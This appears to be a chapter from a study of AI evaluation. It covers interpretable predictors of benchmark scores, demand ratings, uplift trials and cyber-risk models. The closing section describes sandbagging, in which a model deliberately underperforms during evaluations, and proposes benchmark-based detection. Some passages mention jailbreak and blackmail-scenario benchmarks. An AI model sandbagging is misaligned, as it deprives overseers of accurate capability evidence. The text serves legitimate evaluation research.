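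To test whether coding skill itself raises the cyberattack score, a developer could train copies of one model with and without extra coding data and give all of them the cyberattack exercises. If the score rose by about 0.4 for each unit gained in coding, that would support a causal interpretation. But if the extra training also raised unrelated abilities such as history or translation, the developer could not tell whether coding skill or general capability was responsible.

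## Hand-chosen features and deep models as explanations

Importance scores and Shapley values describe a predictor after it has been fitted. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on such explanations for black boxes, which are predictors whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. An explanation added afterwards is in effect a second, simpler predictor. Unless it matches the black box in every case, which would make the black box unnecessary, it misdescribes some cases, and users may not know which. Rudin therefore recommends a predictor that people can read directly wherever one is about as accurate.

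The earlier example of science, coding and cyberattack scores shows how much an explanation can differ from the real calculation. Suppose a neural network predicts cyberattack scores from coding scores alone, and an analyst explains its output with a one-line equation that uses only science scores. Science and coding scores have a correlation of 0.95, so the equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the network's predictions. But it is based on a benchmark that the network never uses, and it fails badly for an AI model that specializes in coding.

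Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Text and images need more work, because someone must first turn them into meaningful features.

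Critics reply that choosing features by hand can make a simple model seem easier to interpret than it is. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), pointed out that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match deep networks, which makes their coefficients harder to interpret. The choice of features also determines what the predictor will miss. Even with clear coefficients, an equation based on five academic benchmarks can't show that a model has learned to operate hacking tools.

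Showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. People could simulate the regression more easily when it had few features and visible coefficients, but seeing the coefficients made them worse at spotting its large errors.

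The two sides are partly answering different questions. A readable equation shows exactly how it produces a prediction, which is what Rudin wants. But we need separate evidence to show that its features are the reason an AI model succeeds or fails.

### Rating 16,108 questions

Zhou and colleagues' demand-scale study (*Nature*, April 2026) compares hand-chosen features with predictors that work from the text of a question. It covers 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Eleven of its 18 scales concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in public sources, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage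 chance that a guess will be wrong, so it is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options.

Zhou and colleagues chose scales that people can understand and that could in principle vary separately. They did not derive the scales from correlations among models' scores, because those correlations change with the models in the sample. For example, their supplement describes two factor analyses of benchmark results, published only months apart. One found three factors and the other found one, most likely because they used different models.

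Choosing scales in advance also lets designers include a feature before it becomes useful. Scales for reasoning may have distinguished poorly between models before developers began training models to reason at length. A procedure that kept only the most predictive features of that period might have dropped them. But designers can leave out something important. The published scales do not fully cover navigation and exclude images and robotics.

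GPT-4o rated every question, following a written description and three example questions for each level. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(L − 1) could answer a question of level L, which is one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues have not calibrated this rule against data on people.

Five of the study's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating samples of 50 questions per scale themselves. Three of them rated each question, and the group settled large disagreements through discussion. GPT-4o's ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the group's final ratings, on an index where 0.7 conventionally counts as good. Because all the raters were authors, this does not show that outsiders would understand the scales in the same way.

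### Reading an ability from a success curve

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their demand on it. At each level they keep only questions on which no other demand is higher. For demand level 3 in natural science, a question with a logical demand of 2 stays in, while one with a logical demand of 4 is left out. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level:

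P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The ability score is the area under the curve from zero upward:

ability = log(1 + e^(ka)) / k

This area nearly equals a when the model almost always succeeds at the easiest level. For very weak models, the area stays above zero even if a is negative.

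In an example from the preprint, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answers 62% of about 3,800 selected questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5 would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would not change because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

The ability score depends on the question set in another way. If most questions that demand level 4 in science also demand level 4 in logic, a model with excellent knowledge but poor logic will get a low science score. According to the supplement, the method depends on how the demands are correlated across the question set. Questions that were each hard in only one way would separate the abilities better.

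Scores above 5 also depend on an assumption. The top rating covers level 5 and everything beyond it, so there are no separate results for levels 6 or 7. Zhou and colleagues set success to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that point half the total weight in the fit. An ability of 7 is therefore an extrapolation, and another curve could fit the observed results about equally well but give a different value.

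The profiles help explain otherwise puzzling scores. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 90.5% of GSM8K, 61.8% of the easy version of OlymMATH (olympiad mathematics), 59.1% of GPQA and 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively, while the hard olympiad questions have demands of about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad questions but more knowledge of natural and applied science, which could explain why the model did slightly worse on GPQA.

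### Ratings compared with text

For each model, Zhou and colleagues fitted a random forest that predicts success on a question from the question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors based on the question's text. One was a random forest that used GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that tend to appear near them. The other was a LLaMA language model fine-tuned to predict success. All results below are averages that give more weight to models with higher accuracy.

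On familiar tasks, the forest with ratings had an AUROC of 0.84, about the same as fine-tuned LLaMA. The forest was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.04 for LLaMA and 0.03 for the embeddings. On tasks withheld from fitting, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.74 for the embeddings, and its calibration error was 0.02.

Withholding whole benchmarks lowered its AUROC to 0.75 and raised its calibration error to 0.04. The two text-based predictors lost much more accuracy. One likely reason is that a question's wording and subject matter can indicate which benchmark it comes from. A predictor can learn that questions in a certain style are usually easy, which doesn't help on a benchmark with another style.

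The forest still loses accuracy on new benchmarks, even though it has more than 16,000 questions per model. Questions from one benchmark resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. If the unexplained part of a model's results had a correlation of 0.1 within each benchmark, and the 20 benchmarks were equal in size, the earlier formula for related models would give an effective sample of about 200 independent questions.

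### Separating the features from the algorithm

The random forests on ratings and on embeddings use the same kind of algorithm, so the 0.07 gap in AUROC between them on new tasks comes mainly from the features. The supplement varies both the features and the algorithm, with these AUROC values:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, all 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
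| Forest, 11 broader groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Forest, six most important ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Forest, without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Forest, only those three | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Forest, one overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 ratings | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |

Logistic regression is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid, so a person can read its 19 coefficients directly. Replacing the forest with logistic regression lowers performance by 0.03 to 0.04. On new tasks, logistic regression nearly matches fine-tuned LLaMA, so the hand-chosen features keep most of their advantage over embeddings even with a very simple algorithm.

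The accuracy lost by using a readable predictor varies greatly from model to model. On new benchmarks, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4o, the same as the forest with six ratings. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it had 0.61, compared with 0.74 for that forest. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.61 and 0.69. Logistic regression here meets Rudin's condition that the readable predictor be about as accurate for GPT-4o, but not for o1. A model that adds up one fitted curve per rating might recover some of the lost accuracy and would still be readable.

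Part of the ratings' value comes from the language model that assigns them. When Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the forest's AUROC on new tasks was 0.809, almost the same as with GPT-4o. With the same scales but the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B as the rater, it was 0.764, below the 0.79 of the text-based predictor, a fine-tuned LLaMA.

The scales also predict somewhat better than a strong rater's general impression. On new benchmarks, GPT-4o's single rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5, gave an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.747 for the full set of 19 ratings. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the single rating achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement. The detailed ratings help more on familiar tasks, where the single rating achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

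A single forest fitted to all 15 models, with the model's name as an extra feature, was almost exactly as accurate as forests fitted to one model each, despite having 15 times as much data. The additional results were for the same questions, so they added no new combinations of demands.

### What the names leave out

The six most important ratings concern recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, unguessability, formal science, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. These names are easy to understand, but nobody can use them alone to follow how the random forest makes a prediction, because it combines the votes of many trees, each with many splits. The list therefore explains less about what makes questions hard for models than it appears to.

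The ability profiles don't solve this problem, because the forest never uses them. It predicts success from ratings and past results, while the profile comes from a separate set of curves. If a model's ability is 2 and a task's demand is 4, that gap may be why the model is likely to fail, but the forest could have predicted failure for another reason.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula that does use the profile. For each of the 18 scales, it computes

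p = 1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

and takes a type of average of these values and the chance of guessing correctly. The average is

S = [(p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

where g is the chance of a correct guess. The best setting was r = 0.25, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. Anyone can check this calculation by hand, but its AUROC was only 0.757 and its calibration error 0.106. Since the formula and the forest discriminate differently, they must sometimes rank questions in a different order, so the formula cannot be a complete account of the forest.

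The formula is easy to read, but it conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' verbal explanation. Suppose a model's abilities exceed the demands of a four-option question by 3 levels on all 18 scales. The formula gives a 90% chance of success. If one ability is instead 2 levels below the demand, the chance drops only to 82%, because the other 18 terms in the average hardly change. But if that ability is essential, the model should usually fail.

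Feature names can also be misleading when the features are benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to a demand if its questions' ratings for that demand have a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. MedCalcBench, presented as a test of medical calculation, is sensitive only to attention and scanning, the ability to find specific details in a text. LSAT, a collection of law-school admission questions, is sensitive to everyday and social knowledge but not to logical reasoning. Readers could therefore infer the wrong ability from a large LSAT coefficient in a sparse equation.

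The LSAT result could also mean that the questions all demand the same high level of logic. Their ratings would then hardly vary, so the benchmark would fail the test even though it requires logic. It could not show how success changes as the demand rises.

A predictor can discriminate fairly well using only the three features that don't describe abilities. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which measure how unusual, long and hard to guess a question is, give an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Exercises can also become harder without requiring more skill. If a model gets each simple addition right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time.

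### Many sparse predictors for one dataset

Rudin's argument is a reason to prefer a readable predictor, but there are often many to choose from. Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With 30 candidate features, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and several of them may fit the data almost equally well while supporting different explanations.

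The science and coding example shows this with two features. An equation that gives science a weight of 0.78 and ignores coding is exactly as accurate as one that does the reverse, and both are almost as accurate as the correct equation, which uses both features. On 20 models, the expected difference in squared error between either short equation and the correct one is 0.016, with a standard error of about 0.017. Even if the analyst knew the best coefficients, she would need about 100 models before the difference reached twice its standard error. Data from more models of the same kind would not help her choose between the two short equations, because they are equally accurate. Yet for a model that scores 2 in science and 0 in coding, the science equation predicts 1.56 and the coding equation predicts 0.

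Lasso would select one of the two partly by chance, and there are far more alternatives in real score matrices. The BenchPress matrix has 133 benchmarks, so there are over 320 million ways to choose five. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's search selected different sets of five under different measures of error. An evaluator who treated the selected set as an explanation of what drives performance would have changed her explanation only because the error measure changed.

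The demand-scale study has the same problem on a larger dataset. Unguessability ranks second in importance, but removing it together with atypicality and volume lowers the AUROC by only 0.011 on familiar tasks, because the other ratings make up for most of the loss. On new benchmarks, the forests with 6, 11 and 19 features are within 0.005 of each other, so there is almost no reason to prefer one feature list to another based on accuracy.

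Rudin sees this abundance as good news, since a large collection of accurate predictors probably contains a readable one. That is a reason to use a readable predictor to make decisions, but it isn't evidence that the predictor's equation reveals the real causes. A better summary lists the features that appear in all the good predictors, those that appear in only some, and how much the predictions differ for unusual models. In the example above, it would show that science and coding are interchangeable for past models and that predictions for specialist models are unreliable.

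Using a deep model doesn't avoid multiplicity and may only make the alternative explanations harder to see. Neural networks can also divide the weight between correlated features differently from one fit to the next, as they did in Zhu and Apley's test.

### Testing an explanation

An analyst can reasonably expect any explanation to be stable, whether it comes from an equation or a network. To test this, the analyst can refit the predictor on random resamples, then with whole model families left out, and check whether the same features remain important. Zhou and colleagues fitted separate forests to three groups of models. The six most important features were the same for the OpenAI and LLaMA models, but in a different order. Four of those six were also in the top six for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whereas two random lists would share about two. Logical reasoning, which ranked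 second for LLaMA, was not in the top ten for the distilled models.

This is a partial pass. All the models answered the same questions, so some of the agreement comes from the choice of questions. The change in logical reasoning may mean that reasoning models handle those demands well. But logical reasoning is strongly correlated with abstraction, and permutation importance is unreliable when features are correlated, so the change could also be an effect of that correlation. The supplement warns against choosing features from one set of models or benchmarks and applying them to another.

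Faithfulness depends only on how well an explanation matches the predictor's output. To test it, an analyst can use the explanation to forecast that output, then calculate R² with the output in place of the true score. The test should include unusual cases, because the science equation in the opening example would appear highly faithful on ordinary models. Logistic regression passes automatically because its equation is the entire calculation, as does the profile-based formula, despite its lower accuracy. A list of important features fails as an explanation of the forest because it doesn't specify what the forest will predict when several features change.

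The demand ratings' best result is their accuracy on benchmarks withheld from fitting, where their advantage over text-based predictors was largest. This would be hard to explain if the ratings only captured quirks of familiar questions. An AUROC of 0.75 still means that, in one in four pairs of a success and a failure, the failure is ranked as the likelier success. The strongest of the 15 models, o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the battery has few good questions at level 5 or above, so the result is only weak evidence about much stronger models.

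The strictest test is to change a task deliberately. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in quantitative reasoning and a curve with a steepness of 1. Researchers could rewrite 200 questions to raise the quantitative demand from 2 to 4 while keeping the required knowledge, length and answer format the same. The curve predicts that success will fall from 73% to 27%. If they instead rewrote the questions without changing any demand, success should stay at 73%. Researchers can test a text-based predictor the same way if they record its predictions before the model answers.

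Zhou and colleagues say their method offers causal explanations. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, they argue that lowering its quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its GSM8K score, while lowering it to 1 would affect it greatly, but they did not test this prediction experimentally. The comparison between the two versions of OlymMATH is closer to an experiment, because the versions differ mostly in their reasoning demands and the model's score falls from 61.8% to 13.3%. However, the versions contain different questions, and the explanation came after the scores were known. According to the supplement, the study did not explore using the ratings to design or generate questions, so a direct test has yet to be done.

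Kearns cites several studies in which changes that should have no effect, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, substantially shifted models' scores. The original and changed versions would normally receive the same demand ratings, so a predictor based on those ratings would give both the same forecast. Zhou and colleagues list this sensitivity to wording among the sources of unpredictability, though they say it has decreased in recent models.

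### When readable features deserve more trust

Hand-chosen features deserve more trust when people can check their meaning without looking at the scores to be predicted, and when predictions based on them remain accurate on unfamiliar tests. The demand ratings partly meet the first condition, and they meet the second better than the text-based predictors do. They are a good basis for estimating whether a known model will solve a new kind of written question, but they don't yet support the claim that reducing a particular demand would make the model succeed.

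An equation fitted to five benchmark scores from 20 models is much weaker as an explanation. The evaluator can check its arithmetic, find a data-entry error or see that it ignores coding. These are advantages over a neural network, especially if she has to justify a decision to a developer. But if other short equations fit equally well, being easier to read doesn't make hers better evidence about what makes a model dangerous.

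To use demand ratings alongside the equation, she could have a strong language model rate the demands of the 40 cyberattack exercises, then compare those ratings with the new model's profile. The comparison would be tentative, because the study used questions with short, checkable answers, while cyberattack exercises involve many steps and tools. If the profile suggested that the new model lacked one ability, she could prepare two versions of several exercises, one with the missing knowledge supplied or the difficult calculation removed, and run the model on both. If it did much better on the easier versions alone, that would be better evidence for the explanation than any coefficient in her table.

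## Predicting harms rather than scores

Even if the evaluator predicts and explains a cyberattack score well, the score measures only what a model does in an exercise. It is evidence of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a real network, but that capability gives a person uplift only if they can access and use it. Uplift leads to harm only if someone who wants to do damage acts on it and gets past the victim's defences.

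Each step weakens the prediction. Suppose that every quantity in the chain depends only on the one before it, in a straight-line relation, and that the three correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The correlation between score and harm is then their product:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

The score would account for about 7% of the variation in harm, even though none of the three links is weak by itself.

Data are also scarcer for uplift and harm than for benchmarks. BenchPress could use thousands of published benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public evaluations of how much language models help people with harmful tasks, and only five of these reported an uplift ratio. No comparable table exists for harm itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish little about their operations,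 victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and failed attacks are rarely recorded.

The public evidence of harm is mostly single cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month. The case is good evidence that such harm occurs, but an analyst can't calculate uplift from it without knowing how many organizations the same person would have extorted without the agent.

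Developers nevertheless write their safety thresholds in terms of the later steps. Microsoft's framework refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. The framework from Magic, a smaller AI company, refers to cutting a malicious expert's costs at least tenfold. Jackson and colleagues compared these frameworks and concluded that many thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little evidence connecting them to the risk.

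### What one measured outcome costs

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of uplift. In this randomized trial, 153 novices attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks with language models or with ordinary internet resources. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the others.

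These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The uplift ratio is therefore 0.79, which taken literally means that the models made people slightly worse. But nine successes are very few. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is compatible with models that cut novices' success by three quarters and with models that more than doubled it. It is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect.

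Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed unaided, a trial needs about 1,050 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly seven times as many as this one had. Even this trial took a lot of work to produce one ratio, for models that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues registered it in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group. They describe it as the largest public randomized trial on novices and dual-use synthetic biology.

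The result also shows why we can't assume that capable models provide uplift. Leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Such benchmarks don't test manual skill, or whether a novice can get the relevant knowledge from a model and apply it over a long task. We can't tell from the completion rates alone which of these obstacles mattered most.

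### Regressing uplift on benchmark scores

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would estimate uplift for new models from human trials of older ones. With a constant added, so that a useless model can have a ratio of 1, it is

uplift = β₀ + β₁ × benchmark₁ + … + βₙ × benchmarkₙ

Each field would have its own benchmarks. For cyberattacks, these might be a general coding test and a set of exercises in exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers would apply the regression to each minor new version and reserve human trials for spot checks and for versions whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

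A regression on five benchmarks has six numbers to fit. By the earlier formula for error with few cases, it needs about 31 comparable results to keep the squared error on a new AI model within 25% of the unavoidable minimum. Running 31 trials the size of the laboratory trial would take about 4,700 participants for a single field. With one benchmark, 11 results would be enough, which is a strong argument for starting with a single capability index.

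The five evaluations that report ratios give nine in total, all in biology and between 0.94 and 2.5. A regression with six fitted numbers and only nine results would have about four times the unavoidable squared error, even if the results were comparable. But they come from different tasks, and ratios from the same evaluation may share a control group. Three of the five evaluations did not disclose how many people took part, so an analyst wouldn't know how much weight to give them. On one kind of planning task, Anthropic's first evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, while a later one gave 1.5. None of the studies discussed here has fitted such a regression.

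More studies would not remove the noise in each measured ratio. Suppose that the logarithm of the true uplift has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, so that a typical model differs from the middle one by a factor of about 1.6. If every trial had the standard error of 0.65 found above, even a predictor that knew the true uplift exactly would have an R² of only

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.65²) = 0.37

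against the measured values. Ratios also break down when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a sign that a model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial it may only be bad luck. With 25 controls who each have a 6.6% chance of success, all of them fail about 18% of the time.

This kind of regression would predict performance on harmless substitute tasks, so someone must also show that the substitutes resemble the dangerous tasks they stand in for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their main text they require an R² above 0.25 on new data, but in their appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of only 0.06 and would leave 94% of the variation in uplift on the other task unexplained.

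### Estimating the steps of an attack

Murray and colleagues avoid the shortage of uplift trials by asking for judgements instead. They built nine risk models, which are calculations of the yearly economic damage from one type of cyberattack, such as phishing by amateurs or ransomware against small firms. Each multiplies four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

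Modest changes in all four add up, as in this invented case.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $10 million | $22 million |

Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps. They list the required steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, and estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the one before it did. An attack with three steps whose chances are 50%, 40% and 25% would succeed 5% of the time.

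They first estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Next, an expert considers the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can complete on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities). The expert then estimates the factor if attackers had that model, and gives a highest and a lowest plausible value. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

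Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, and revised them after a group discussion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

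For the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two results for the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

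Multiplication makes such disagreements larger. If each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. If an expert's pessimism makes all four estimates too high, the product can be 16 times too high.

With the best AI of October 2025, seven of the nine scenarios showed more expected damage than without AI. The other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, showed less. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to the narrow ranges it gave. For quantities they used a distribution whose average is

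(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An estimate with a most likely value of 1 and a range of 0 to 20 has an average of 4. If the range narrows to 0 to 4, the average drops to 1.3, even though the most likely value is still 1. A risk can therefore look smaller just because the estimator is more confident.

Phishing showed the largest increase with the AI of that time, and its estimates had the least support from benchmarks. Cybench and BountyBench don't test deceiving people, and Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark that does. The language model's stated reasons for its estimate were claims about how well current AI could write personalized messages and collect information about targets.

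Nobody can backtest these results, because no dataset records both the benchmark scores of the AI that attackers used and the damage they did, so for now the results are a careful summary of opinion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their approach has a practical advantage over the regression because it can produce an estimate now for abilities that no model yet has, and because critics can dispute one factor at a time. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are calculations of the same type, because analysts can revise each probability when new evidence arrives.

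### Harmful ability and harmful behaviour

The general capability factor predicts many benchmark scores, so it might predict safety results too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this idea for a different reason in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They computed the first principal component of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between this component and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.

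| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
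| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |

About half of the benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with capability. This makes those benchmarks poor evidence of progress in safety, because a larger model would score higher without any work on safety. But a strong correlation, whether positive or negative, is useful for predicting results. The correlation of −0.86 means that more capable models knew more about hazardous subjects, and the general factor predicted this knowledge about as well as it predicted moral knowledge.

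Behaviour was harder to predict. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.1, even assuming the models are independent. The sycophancy result is clearer, so capability does sometimes predict a behaviour. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a change in training could weaken or reverse the relationship.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They seemed at first to have found a trade-off among seven models, where those that were better at recognizing harmless records of agents' actions were less safe when asked to carry out harmful tasks themselves (rank correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation beyond ±0.5. A developer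 who had stopped at seven models might have built a predictor on a spurious correlation.

They also measured how capability, represented by MMLU and GPQA scores, related to three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The larger group in the last column includes the original models.

| Outcome | Models of 2024–25 | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at multi-step retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | – |
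| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Safe responses to jailbreak prompts | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Capability predicted success at useful work moderately well. Its relation to the two safety outcomes was positive for one and negative for the other, and it shifted when Wang and colleagues added models, although the shifts are within the margin of error. The developer was more informative about both safety outcomes. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in the blackmail results and 57% in the jailbreak results, whereas capability alone accounted for about 3% and 12% in the larger group of models. These figures come from only seven developers with a few models each. By contrast, BenchPress predicted capabilities almost as well without other models from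 the same developer. Predictions of behaviour should probably include the developer as a feature.

A further difficulty is that some safety scores mix ability with willingness. AgentHarm, one of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In a simplified form,

harmful completion = chance of attempting × chance of succeeding when attempting

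A weak model that attempts 80% of harmful tasks and succeeds at 20% of those completes 16%, as does a strong model that attempts 20% and succeeds at 80%. They get the same safety score, but removing the strong model's tendency to refuse would raise its completion rate to 80%, while the weak model's can't rise above 20%. A predictor fitted to the combined score would miss this difference, so an evaluator should ask for the attempt and success rates separately.

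Safety benchmarks with the same label may rank models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 with usable results. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models similarly. But benchmarks labelled as tests of bias, refusal or safety detection often had near-zero or negative correlations with others under the same label. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

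Part of the disagreement comes from how the tests are built. When Desai and colleagues compared pairs of benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Some tests also measure something other than what they are meant to. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text says only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other tests of bias.

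Weak agreement between the tests means that "safety" scores can't be predicted from a few known ones the way mathematics scores can. The tests aren't necessarily bad, because refusing dangerous requests and avoiding stereotypes may each consist of several separate habits. The general factor is a reasonable basis for estimating what a model could do if someone wanted it to cause harm. But to find out how the model tends to behave, the evaluator has to test that behaviour in a setting close to the one she is worried about.

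### A trend that fell behind

Even for harmful capabilities, a simple predictor can go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later revised that to 4.7 months. Two models from 2026 then exceeded the faster trend too.

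Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. Planners who used the slower rate to look a year ahead would have expected tasks less than half as long as the faster rate implies. They would have had little warning from the usual margin of error around a trend line, because it reflects how far past models scattered around the line and assumes that the slope stays the same. A trend is still useful as a low estimate for planning, provided that someone refits it with each major release and treats a result above the line as a reason to expect more such results.

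### What scores leave out

Capability tests don't measure how well a developer's safeguards work. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, since determined people could get around existing safeguards or modify models that anyone can download. They suggest that later versions multiply the expected damage by the chance that an attacker gains access. If safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten, the expected damage would fall by 90% while every benchmark score stayed the same. Safeguards therefore need separate tests, and a failure discovered after release could quickly undo the whole reduction.

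The score matrix also has no data on users' intentions. The number of people who want to carry out an attack depends on money, politics and the risk of arrest, and AI may change that number by making an attack look easier. Volunteers in a trial aren't a sample of those people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that safety studies focus on the most a determined attacker could gain, whereas ordinary studies of AI assistance measure the average gain of typical users.

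A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability or refuses during an evaluation. Benchmark prediction could help detect this. If a model's general scores imply 60% on a set of cyberattack exercises and it achieves 25%, the gap is a reason to look at the transcripts. It doesn't prove deception, because refusals, missing tools or training that removed specific knowledge could also produce the gap. The check fails if the source models sandbagged too, because their lowered scores would make the predictions too low.

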